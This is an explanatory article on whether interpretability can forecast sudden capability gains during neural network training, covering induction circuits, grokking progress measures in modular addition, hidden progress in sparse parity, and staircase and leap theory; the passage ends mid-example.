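# Predicting sudden capability gains in neural networks when later circuits depend on earlier, unknown ones

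## What would it mean to foresee a sudden capability gain?

A sudden capability gain is a short stretch of training in which a neural network goes from failing at a task to doing it well, after a much longer stretch in which its results hardly changed. A capability is something a model can do, such as continuing a repeated passage or adding two five-digit numbers, and a test of the model's behaviour defines it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that if a hazardous ability can appear with a little more training, tests of the half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside networks, hope to improve on such tests by measuring the mechanisms behind a capability while they are still forming.

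### Training, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, computes a score called the loss that measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. A language model receives text in pieces called tokens and predicts each next one, so its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Importantly for sudden gains, training strengthens a part of the network only if a slightly stronger version of that part would already lower the loss.

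Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so researchers can later run any test on the model as it was at each saved point. The loss alone is a poor guide to particular abilities because it averages over every kind of prediction. Barez and colleagues cite a proposal by Michaud and colleagues (2023) that a model learns many small units of ability, each abruptly. In this proposal, some units come up in the data far more often than others, so the model learns them at different times and the total loss falls smoothly.

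Nearly all present language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token's position to another's. At the current position *t* a head computes a query, and at that position and every earlier position *s* it computes a key and a value. It then compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

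$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A position with a well-matching key gets a large weight, and the head "attends" to it. The head adds a weighted mixture of the values to the current token's vector, where later layers can use it.

A circuit is a set of network components (heads, neurons, weights) that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test a suspected circuit by ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and seeing what the model can still do. They can also ablate everything except the circuit. In practice, circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

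### The induction circuit

One of the best-understood circuits in language models continues a sequence that has already occurred in the same text. Take the sequence

A B C A B

in which each letter stands for some token. The model has just read the second B, and C is the sensible prediction, because C followed B last time. Two attention heads, one in an earlier layer than the other, produce that prediction.

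The previous-token head acts first. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies information about it into the current token's vector. The first B is now marked "after A", and C is marked "after B". The induction head is in a later layer. At the second B, its query encodes B and its keys encode the marks, so the best match is C, which is marked "after B". The head attends to C and copies it forward as the prediction. This process doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so the circuit also works on sequences that never occurred in the training data. Exact copying is a simplification. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit of this kind can also give partial weight to near matches, much as older statistical language models blended evidence from longer and shorter contexts.

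*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers text made of random tokens in which one stretch occurs twice. In such text, the previous token carries information about the next only inside the repeat. A previous-token head on its own therefore writes information that no other component uses, and an induction head on its own lacks the information it needs to find a match. Neither head lowers the loss without the other, so at the start nothing in training favors either. Yet small transformers trained on this task do acquire the two-head circuit, and they do so abruptly. In ordinary prose, the previous word helps to predict the next in other ways too, so a previous-token head may be useful before any induction head exists.

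The previous-token head is an example of an earlier circuit, and the induction head is a dependent circuit, useful only once the earlier one exists. (A single head can count as a circuit; "the induction circuit" means the pair.) An experiment by Olsson and colleagues (2022), which Barez and colleagues describe, supports this dependence in language models. Olsson's team changed the attention calculation so that it supplied the previous-token information without a previous-token head. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context to improve their predictions, which they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the jump came sooner.

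Once researchers know what an induction head does, they can easily track its formation during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens, repeated once. In the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came after the current token in the first copy. Each head's score at a checkpoint is its average attention to those positions, and its formation window is the range of checkpoints over which the score jumps.

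### Phase changes, emergence and progress measures

A phase change is a short period of training in which a capability or a loss improves quickly after a plateau. The standard example is the formation of the induction circuit. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues, in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They measured how much a model gains from extra context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. This gain rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window, while the overall loss curve had only a small bump.

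Barez and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues (2024) later found, in controlled settings, that many attention heads became induction-like gradually and that their combined effect produced the sharp jump. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore follow gradual changes inside the model, which is the main reason to hope that it can be foreseen.

Researchers use "emergence" for the abrupt appearance of a capability, either across fully trained models of increasing scale or across checkpoints of a single training run. In the first case, for example, small models fail at multi-step arithmetic and a larger one succeeds. What follows is mainly about emergence during one run, because a researcher can follow the same head or weight from one checkpoint to the next, whereas no head in a larger model corresponds by construction to a head in a smaller one. The two kinds of emergence may still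 have a common cause. Kendiukhov cites evidence that a model's training loss predicts its abilities better than its number of parameters does. If so, some jumps across scale would be phase changes that the smaller models never reached. Researchers separately dispute whether certain jumps come only from the scoring metric.

Grokking is a kind of phase change in which accuracy on unseen data rises suddenly, long after the network has memorised its training data. It occurs almost exclusively in small, closed tasks, such as the modular addition that Nanda and colleagues studied. Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that quantitative results about grokking carry over to training large language models.

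In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the idea of measuring what happens during the plateau. They trained small networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a string of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of *k* of them, but the network has to learn which *k*. A guess that gets even one position wrong has no correlation with the answer, so finding only some of the positions doesn't improve accuracy. Most of the networks showed no improvement for a long time and then solved the puzzle quickly.

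One might suppose that they had been searching at random until they hit on the answer. Random search, however, would sometimes succeed almost at once, and in a million trials Barak and colleagues saw no such early success. They also tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value,

$$\rho_t = \max_i \, |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|,$$

and this quantity revealed gradual progress while the loss and the accuracy stood still. They gave the name "progress measure" to any single number that one can compute from the state of training and that predicts the time to success. Nanda and colleagues asked for more: the quantity should change more smoothly than the capability, come before the phase change and have a causal link to it. That stricter sense is the useful one for forecasting. A number that merely happened to rise beforehand in one run could fail to do so in the next.

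### Forecast, detection and explanation

A forecaster has to say in advance which capability they mean, whether it will appear in this run, when, and with what confidence. "Induction will appear between steps 4,000 and 5,000, with 90 per cent confidence" is easy to check, while "something will change soon" is hard to refute. If a forecaster makes many predictions with 90 per cent confidence, about nine in ten should be right. The lead time is the distance between the forecast and the event, measured in training steps, tokens or compute.

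Testing a forecast of whether a capability will appear requires some runs in which it never does, because only those runs can reveal false alarms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, shows what this involves even for induction in tiny models. The experiment used 45 transformers trained on an invented language. Thirty shared one configuration and differed only in their random seeds. Ten more were trained on the same language without any repetition, so induction offered no benefit, and five had a single layer, in which the circuit cannot exist. One large, expensive training run cannot provide such a control group.

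Missed warnings and false alarms may not be equally harmful. Barez and colleagues recount work by Biderman and colleagues (2023) on predicting which training texts a model will memorise. Biderman and colleagues argued that a missed warning is worse, because the developer then pays for a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run.

Detection is a more modest achievement than prediction. A researcher who notices the bump in the loss curve, or a sudden turn in the loss on one group of examples, has found a phase change that has already begun. That may be early enough to stop a run, but it gives no advance warning. Explanation comes later still. The researcher analyzes the finished model to work out the circuit, devises a measure of it and computes that measure on the old checkpoints. The resulting curve may rise before the jump, but nobody could have plotted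 it at the time. Barez and colleagues judge nearly all the evidence for early warning from model internals to be retrospective in this way.

A prediction can also use information from the future in less obvious ways. On the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda recalled a rough extrapolation that predicted when grokking would occur to within about 500 epochs (passes through the training data), but only when it used checkpoints from the whole run, including those after the date of the prediction.

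### What the forecaster knows

How much a forecaster can measure depends on what researchers have already discovered. In the best case, the forecaster knows both the capability and an earlier circuit it depends on. For induction, the forecaster would score previous-token heads at each checkpoint and test whether their growth predicts when induction will appear. The previous-token head would then serve as a precursor, a measurable sign that regularly appears before the capability.

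More often a developer can name a capability and write a test for it without knowing anything about the circuit behind it. This is true of most of the abilities that worry people. The developer can run the test at every checkpoint but has no particular attention head to score, and a model that fails the test completely may look the same whether it will gain the ability in a day or in a year.

The forecaster may also know neither the capability nor the circuit. They then have only general warning signals, which are quantities they can compute without knowing what will appear. For example, the ability to learn from earlier context drew notice only in 2019 and 2020, with OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Elhage and colleagues described the two-head circuit in 2021. Someone training a transformer in 2018 could have seen a small bump in the loss but would have had neither a name for the ability nor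 a test for it.

These cases share a difficulty that Daniel Filan raised when he interviewed Nanda for AXRP. A researcher may not know which circuits to look for, and some circuits may appear only after others. Nanda agreed that this was a fair criticism and added that his team had needed to understand the finished circuit before it could design a measure of its growth. This leaves the question of what researchers can measure when the circuit that matters cannot form until another one does.

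## Why does measuring a known circuit not reveal an unknown one?

Nanda and colleagues worked out in unusually complete detail how one circuit adds numbers in a small transformer. They used that knowledge to define two progress measures, which they tracked through training. The measures began to change thousands of epochs before the network could solve problems it had not seen. But the team could define the measures only because it already had the finished network, and a second network trained on the same task would have needed a different version of each.

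### Addition as rotation

In addition modulo 113, sums wrap round to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an "=" token. At the "=", the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that only weights that help with the training examples stay large.

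The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed in an early version that activity inside the network was strangely periodic. The explanation turned out to be that the network handles numbers as angles. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, the number *a* becomes a rotation by the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding 113 to *a* adds *k* complete turns and changes nothing, so the wrapping-round needs no separate step. The network's first set of weights, the embedding, supplies the sines and cosines of the two angles, $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$. The attention heads and neurons then multiply these together to obtain the angle of the sum:

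$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

They do the same for the sine. The output weights turn the result back by the angle of each candidate answer *c*, which makes the logit for *c* approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

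A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves separates right from wrong much better. The network in the main experiment settled on five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues ablated any one of them from the logits, the loss rose considerably. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, because what remained of the other frequencies had been making the predictions worse.

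### Two losses and three phases

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves, which makes it possible to remove individual frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the network's logits for all 12,769 pairs. To calculate restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies, then computed the loss from those. This estimates how well the addition circuit would do if nothing else in the network interfered.

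To compute excluded loss, they did the reverse, deleting the waves at the key frequencies, keeping all the others and measuring the loss on the training pairs. The deletion should raise the loss if the network has come to rely on the circuit, but have little effect if it has only memorised its answers, because memorised answers should be spread thinly over all the waves. Nanda granted on AXRP that this reasoning could fail, since memorisation could happen to use the same waves, but he thought it probably held in practice.

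Nanda and colleagues used these two quantities to divide the main run into three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training data. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high. The circuit formed from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. Training and test losses stayed flat during this phase, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The third phase, cleanup, lasted until about epoch 14,000. Weight decay removed the memorised answers, which the network no longer needed because the circuit could do the same job with smaller weights. Test loss dropped suddenly in this phase, after the circuit had formed.

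So excluded loss gave about 8,000 epochs of notice, at least in hindsight. There is also some evidence that it doesn't rise regardless. In a run without weight decay the network never grokked, and its excluded loss never went up. (That is one run, which the team chose as typical.)

A rising curve still doesn't show when the change will come. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the first only in their random seed. All five finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Someone watching excluded loss rise could reasonably have expected a change, but not known whether it was 2,000 or 8,000 epochs away. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general criterion for predicting the timing.

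### How much one must know in advance

A researcher training such a network for the first time couldn't compute restricted loss at epoch 2,000, because the definition contains the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the output weights of the finished network. Frequencies from an earlier run wouldn't help either, because they differ between seeds. One of the other seeds ended with 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another with 40, 44 and 53. There are 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, and the researcher wouldn't know in advance that there would be five.

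A footnote in the paper describes a way to manage without the list of frequencies, which is to compute excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and take the largest value. This works for any network trained on the task, and Nanda and colleagues say that the resulting curves look broadly similar to the originals. But the researcher still has to know that the network will add numbers using waves in *a* + *b*, and nobody on the team knew this before they reverse-engineered a trained network.

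They also tracked the Gini coefficient of the network's weights, a quantity that requires fewer assumptions. Economists use it to measure income inequality. Here it is zero when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches one when a few hold nearly all the strength. To compute it, a researcher must suspect that waves are the right description, but needn't know which frequencies will matter or how the network will combine them. In the main run it stayed fairly flat at first and rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was also dropping.

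| Quantity | What the researcher must already know | What it did in the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | The algorithm and this network's key frequencies | Began to fall during circuit formation |
| Excluded loss | The algorithm and this network's key frequencies | Rose from about epoch 1,400 |
| Largest excluded loss for any one frequency | The algorithm | Broadly similar to excluded loss |
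| Gini coefficient of the weights | That waves are a useful description | Rose sharply after about epoch 9,400 |
| Sum of squared weights | Nothing about the solution | Fell from about epoch 1,400, faster after 9,400 |

Among the measures built on waves, then, those that required less knowledge of the algorithm gave later signals. Even without knowing the algorithm, someone who plotted the strength of each frequency in the embedding might have noticed something odd early. When Nanda made that plot for epoch 7,000, some 2,000 epochs before test loss began to move, a few frequencies already stood out. But the task gives no reason to try a Fourier transform unless one has already thought of addition as rotation.

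The sum of squared weights can be measured without a theory of the solution, and it fell early. The fall is only weak evidence that a circuit is forming, because weight decay should push the weights down once the training loss is near zero, as Nanda and colleagues point out. It also doesn't show which circuit is forming.

Even on the same task, a measure can miss the circuit if the network is trained differently. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. Three networks trained with a dropout rate of one half reached over 99.95 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. Their embeddings had Gini coefficients, which measure concentration in a few frequencies, of between 0.20 and 0.26, against 0.75 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay on 40 to 70 per cent of the pairs. The logits still followed the wave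 formula fairly well, so these networks were probably using some version of the same algorithm. Someone relying on a concentrated embedding as the sign of the circuit would have missed that they had learned to add.

Computing restricted loss also requires the network's output on every possible input. This is easy with 12,769 pairs, but no one can do it for a language model, whose possible inputs are all texts up to some length.

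### The change at epoch 43,000

In 2022, before the published analysis, Nanda trained a network of this design for 50,000 epochs. At about epoch 43,000, long after the network had grokked, he saw a second, tiny phase change. Training loss and a metric closely related to restricted loss fell, while test loss rose. The network also began to attend significantly to the "=" token, which it had practically never done before. Nanda guessed that another circuit was developing, but said he hadn't investigated it properly, and ended his analysis at an earlier checkpoint. The published experiments run for 40,000 epochs.

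The measures did register this event, but it was visible only when the curve was magnified, and they didn't explain it. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the attention from "=" to itself averaged between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent in each head, and removing it made no difference to performance. They reasonably left it out, so that each head's attention was divided only between *a* and *b* and the rest of the mathematics became tractable. But the attention from "=" to itself is what changed at epoch 43,000. A description of the first circuit could therefore be completely accurate and still not cover the second development.

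Still, nobody has shown that the later change depended on the addition circuit. The change also wasn't a capability gain, because it made the network slightly worse on unseen pairs. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer with the same modulus and dimensions that grokked and later stopped generalising ("anti-grokking"). That may or may not be related to what Nanda saw.

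Working backwards from a finished network could also miss circuits that formed during training and later disappeared. On AXRP, Nanda compared them to vestigial organs, since a circuit might be useful early in training and then be replaced by a better one. He knew of no concrete example but said he would be very surprised if there were none. If such a circuit had helped a later one to form, the finished network might contain little sign of the earlier circuit.

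Ordinary addition is a simpler example of several changes in one run. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with fresh random examples at every step. The answer has six digits, counting a leading 0 or 1, and the network learned each digit in its own phase change. The first began around step 150 and the second around step 270, but the second wasn't visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of the first. Nanda found that the order varied between runs, although the two leading digits tended to come first. He had expected the last digit to be the easiest, since it never depends on a carry. So a sensible guess about what the network would learn first was wrong, even though the task was fully specified and every digit was scored separately.

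### Where a target could come from

The limits that Nanda and colleagues list mostly concern scale and timing. They studied one circuit on one task, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the measures apply only to small networks that do modular addition. They don't list the possibility that some circuits appear only after others. When Filan raised this possibility on AXRP, Nanda mainly addressed a different weakness, the lack of a threshold at which a progress measure starts to matter. He agreed that a measure without such a threshold is much less satisfying, though still better than being taken by surprise.

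In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues sketch three ways interpretability might still help predict emergence in large models. The most ambitious is to understand large models as thoroughly as this small one and use the parts of each mechanism as progress measures. They are unsure whether interpretability will ever scale that far. Even if it does, the method requires a model that already has the mechanism. It could give developers warning about the next model, but they would have no such measure for the first model to form a new circuit.

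They find it more plausible that researchers will understand small models completely and large ones in fragments, and will use the small models to decide what to look for in the large ones. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads this way. On AXRP, Nanda suggested fine-tuning a smaller model to have the ability in question, or training a toy model on an artificial version of the task, and then reverse-engineering that model. He had some suggestive evidence that a toy transformer uses waves for ordinary base-10 addition too, and wanted to know whether large language models do the same. This approach could work well for a dependent circuit if the small model forms both that circuit and the earlier one it depends on. It would fail for an ability that appears only in large models, or that large models produce by a different mechanism.

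The remaining possibility is to do without human understanding. Automated tools might produce useful measures that nobody can interpret, or researchers might find a quantity that works on any task, test it on many small networks they do understand, and then apply it to large ones. Such a quantity would give only a general warning, so the developer wouldn't know what was about to appear, which matters a good deal when deciding whether to stop the run.

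### Traces in the untrained network

One possible objection is that the unknown circuit is already partly present early in training, because some of the random initial weights may by chance resemble parts of the eventual solution. If so, a researcher could in principle find the circuit before it does anything.

Eric Michaud, then a PhD student at MIT, made an animation that seems to support this. He took the directions along which a trained network's embedding varies most, where the numbers lie on a circle, and projected the embedding from every stage of training onto them. The numbers already looked roughly circular at the start. On AXRP, Nanda described a similar check. In the random embedding, the direction that ended up representing a particular wave was already more related to that wave than he would have expected by chance, though he couldn't remember exactly which way round he had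 made the comparison.

In both checks, the finished network determines where to look. A random embedding contains a little of every frequency, and the animation shows the few that the trained network ends up using. A forecast would need a rule that selects those frequencies from the random weights alone.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives such a rule for an idealised case. Each neuron's input and output weights start with a mix of all frequencies. For each frequency, the input and output waves are out of step by a random amount. If all frequencies start at the same strength and neurons don't influence one another, each frequency grows independently, and the one whose waves were least out of step at the start becomes the strongest and remains so throughout training. One could therefore predict each neuron's strongest frequency before training begins.

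This predicts the outcome from initial conditions, but the prediction doesn't extend to the transformer. With 512 independent neurons and 56 frequencies, nearly every frequency should win in at least one neuron. Nanda did find a cluster of neurons for every frequency when he trained a simpler network without attention. His transformer kept only five frequencies, so something beyond the competition inside single neurons must have eliminated the rest. Researchers still read the frequencies from each network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for example, ranks them by their strength in the network's first-layer weights, then keeps or removes the leading ones and compares the effect with doing the same to randomly chosen frequencies.

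Evidence of early structure is stronger at a later stage, after memorisation and before grokking. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies simple networks whose input weights come to resemble square waves. The phase of each output wave (its offset along the cycle) is the sum of the phases of the two input waves, as addition by rotation requires. The study extracted these phases and put them into idealised networks with clean waves. In the most striking comparison, the idealised networks reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, while the trained ones reached 0.40 per cent. The idealised networks also had substantial accuracy when the phases came from checkpoints at which the real network hadn't generalised at all. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present.

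That conclusion is fair for the weights, but some of the idealised networks' accuracy must come from having the right form, which the researchers supplied. Someone who had never heard of the rotation algorithm would have no reason to extract phases from the same checkpoint.

All these methods rely on knowing that waves are the right thing to look for. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises this as a problem for theory, because the fact that waves can represent modular addition doesn't explain why training should find them, and an earlier analysis had to assume they were relevant. The paper tries to derive the structure from statistical regularities in the training data. It says that its framework extends to other tasks, such as XOR (deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true), and can predict before training starts what structures the weights may form. If that worked generally,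 a researcher could learn what to look for without a finished network. So far the predictions concern modular addition, whose solution was public years earlier, and similarly small problems. A harder test would be to predict the structure for a task whose learned solution nobody has yet analyzed, and then train the network.

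## Is there anything to measure before the earlier circuit exists?

A researcher can measure a circuit early only if training has already begun to build it, and whether it has begun depends on gradients. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and it determines how far each training step moves the weight. When the gradient is zero, only noise and weight decay can move the weight.

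In 2022 Nanda offered a speculative explanation of why any circuit made of several parts might appear suddenly. The two heads of the induction circuit, for example, start with gradients close to zero on random tokens, because each needs the other. Once one head is roughly in place, improving the other becomes useful, which makes the first more useful. The gradients grow together, and improvement accelerates until the circuit is complete. This leaves open what starts the process, since the circuit would never form if both gradients were exactly zero at the start.

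He considered three explanations of how circuits form anyway. The first is that the random initial weights contain weak fragments of many circuits. For example, a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous token, which an early version of the induction head could use slightly. The second is that the weights wander at random until a half-formed pair of heads happens to work. The third is that one part of a circuit is useful by itself and forms first, much as eyes may have begun as a useful light-sensitive membrane and gained a lens later.

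Of the three explanations, Nanda thought weak fragments were the most important, though he expected all three to contribute. A previous-token head is useless by itself on random tokens, so the comparison with eyes, where each part has its own use, can't explain that case. Random wandering seemed unlikely to find something as specific as an induction circuit. The differences matter a lot to a forecaster because fragments would give a small signal that grows from the start of training, wandering would give none until it happened to succeed, and a part with its own use could be found before anyone knew what else it would later support.

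### Two circuits in numbers

An invented example, much simpler than any real network, shows how large these early signals might be. Let a circuit have two parts with strengths *a* and *b*, and let its loss be

$$L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$$

so that the circuit is complete when *ab* = 1. Both strengths start at 0.01. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, *a* grows at the rate *b*(1 − *ab*) and *b* grows at the rate *a*(1 − *ab*). Each part needs the other in order to grow, and since they start equal they stay equal.

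Now add a dependent circuit with strengths *c* and *d*, also starting at 0.01, and the loss

$$L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab\cdot cd)^2$$

The growth rate of *c* is *ab* · *d* · (1 − *ab* · *cd*), which has the first circuit's strength, *ab*, as a factor. For simplicity, we assume that the second loss does not affect *a* and *b*.

| Time | *a* | Fall in first loss | *c* | Fall in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
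| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 0.074 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.0001% |
| 4.06 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.012 | 0.007% |
| 6.08 | 0.97 | 99.8% | 0.045 | 0.4% |
| 8.66 | 1.00 | over 99.9% | 0.50 | 44% |

At time 2, *a* has grown about 7.4-fold while the first loss has fallen by only 1 per cent. Someone who knew to plot *a* would have clear warning of the drop. Over the same period, *c* has grown by 0.3 per cent, which the noise of real training would easily hide. When *a* reaches one half, *c* has grown by only 15 per cent. Even when *ab* reaches 0.95, *cd* is about 0.002.

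While *cd* is small, the equations give a simple rule:

$$c \approx \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{1-ab}}$$

By this rule, *c* has grown tenfold only when the first circuit is 99 per cent complete. Each circuit takes about 2.1 units of time to go from 7.4 times its starting strength to one half, so the second isn't inherently more sudden than the first. But for the second circuit that period begins near time 6.6, after the first is practically finished.

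The timing also depends on the starting values and the number of parts. If *a* and *b* started at 0.001, *a* would reach one half about 2.3 units later, and if both started at exactly zero, they would stay there. If the first circuit had three parts, each starting at 0.01 and growing in proportion to the product of the other two, they would take about 98 units to reach one half instead of 4. After 50 units, each part would only have doubled. Hidden progress would still occur, but most of it would come near the end.

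### The signal hidden in sparse parity

Barak and colleagues found a similar pattern when they worked out why networks make progress on sparse parity, the puzzle in which the answer is the product of *k* unknown numbers out of *n*. They first considered a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. It outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. With a loss that rewards agreement between the output and the right answer, the average gradient of weight *i* is

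$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\; x_i\; \mathbf{1}\{\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0\}\right]$$

Here *S* is the set of relevant positions and $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the inputs at those positions, which is the right answer. The last factor is 1 when the sum of the inputs is at least zero, and 0 otherwise.

If position *i* is relevant, $x_i$ occurs twice in the expression and cancels, because its square is 1. What remains is a product of *k* − 1 inputs. If *i* is irrelevant, nothing cancels and the product has *k* + 1 inputs. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly the neuron's on-off switch correlates with products of *k* − 1 inputs or with products of *k* + 1. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients, since any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of such products, much as a sound is a sum of waves. Barak and colleagues define a function as having a Fourier gap of size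 γ at *S* if

$$|\hat f(S^-)| \ge |\hat f(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ obtained by removing one position from *S* and every $S^+$ obtained by adding one. A gap means that the relevant weights have larger gradients than the rest, even though the network can't yet answer better than chance.

The gap is small. With 31 inputs, four of them relevant, the known Fourier coefficients of majority voting give each relevant weight an average gradient of about 0.0025 in size and each irrelevant weight about 0.0003. In a batch of 128 examples, random variation in each gradient is about 0.06, or about 25 times the relevant signal. One step therefore reveals almost nothing, but over many steps the noise tends to cancel while the signal accumulates. The largest distance any weight has moved worked as a progress measure because the movement of the weights roughly estimates the average gradient. Barak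 and colleagues also found that a hidden progress measure could distinguish this gradual amplification from training on noise.

In principle, a researcher could find the relevant inputs before training starts by averaging the gradient over a large batch. But the number of examples needed grows roughly as $n^{k-1}$, so the measurement could take as much data as training. It also requires labelled examples of the task, so a researcher who couldn't name the capability wouldn't know which gradient to average.

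Barak and colleagues proved how long the plateau lasts in a more specialised network. They divided the inputs into *k* groups, each with one relevant input. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. The average gradient of a relevant weight is then, apart from its sign, the product of the relevant weights in the other groups. This is the same mutual dependence as between *a* and *b*. For *k* of at least three, they showed that the share of training time spent with an error of 49 per cent or more is at least

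$$1-O\left((n/k)^{1-k/2}\right)$$

where guessing gives an error of 50 per cent. With four groups of 100 inputs, that is all but about 1 per cent of the time, ignoring constant factors. The relevant weights grow throughout. In the three-group version they have roughly doubled by the halfway point, as in the invented three-part circuit.

Barak and colleagues also observed that the time to success depended heavily on a network's initial weights and much less on which examples it received. Networks trained from the same initial weights with different random batches finished at similar times. So at least in this puzzle, much of the information about timing is already in the weights at the start, though it is hard to extract without running the training.

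### Staircases and leaps

The parity puzzle has no useful intermediate stage. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, asked what changes when there is one. They compared two functions of *d* inputs, only three of which matter, with each input again +1 or −1:

$$h_1 = x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

As before, the network starts with no information about which three inputs matter. Both functions contain the same hardest term, and methods that fit a weighted sum of fixed features need at least on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either one. But Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn $h_2$ from a number of examples proportional to $d$, and that it can't learn $h_1$ from that few.

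The difference comes from the order in which the terms become useful. The term $x_1$ correlates with a single input, so the network can learn it quickly. Once the network responds to $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ makes $x_2$ much easier to find, and $x_1x_2x_3$ then does the same for $x_3$. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. Abbe and colleagues showed that, in the kind of training they studied, this property is necessary for learning with on the order of *d* examples, and nearly always sufficient. The exceptions involve exact symmetries, as in $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$.

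For a function without the property, they found that some weights never move in the limit of very many inputs. For example, with $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$, the weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$ start at effectively zero in this limit and evolve identically. Their growth rate is proportional to their size, so they stay at zero even after the network has learned $x_1$. A researcher could measure these weights perfectly and still learn nothing about the later term. In a real network, they start slightly away from zero and can eventually grow.

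Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the analysis to functions that require several new inputs at once. They defined a function's leap as the largest number of new inputs that any term brings in, when the terms are in the best possible order:

$$\mathrm{Leap}(h)=\min_{\pi}\max_i\left|S_{\pi(i)}\setminus\bigcup_{j<i}S_{\pi(j)}\right|$$

Here the $S$'s are the sets of inputs in the different terms, and π is an ordering of them. The staircase $h_2$ has a leap of 1, and the bare product $h_1$ has a leap of 3. They conjecture that learning a function with leap *L* takes about $d^{\max(L-1,1)}$ training steps, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, this suggests on the order of 100 steps for the staircase and 10,000 for the bare product.

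Later terms have some influence on training even before the network learns the earlier ones, but this influence is weaker the more inputs the network has yet to find. According to Abbe and colleagues, a product of *k* inputs initially gives the weights on those inputs a gradient signal of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, where $d$ is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the signals from $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ have relative sizes of roughly 1, 1/10 and 1/100.

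One of their experiments contained a chain of four terms, with the full target

$$x_1 + x_1x_2\cdots x_5 + x_1x_2\cdots x_9 + x_1x_2\cdots x_{14}$$

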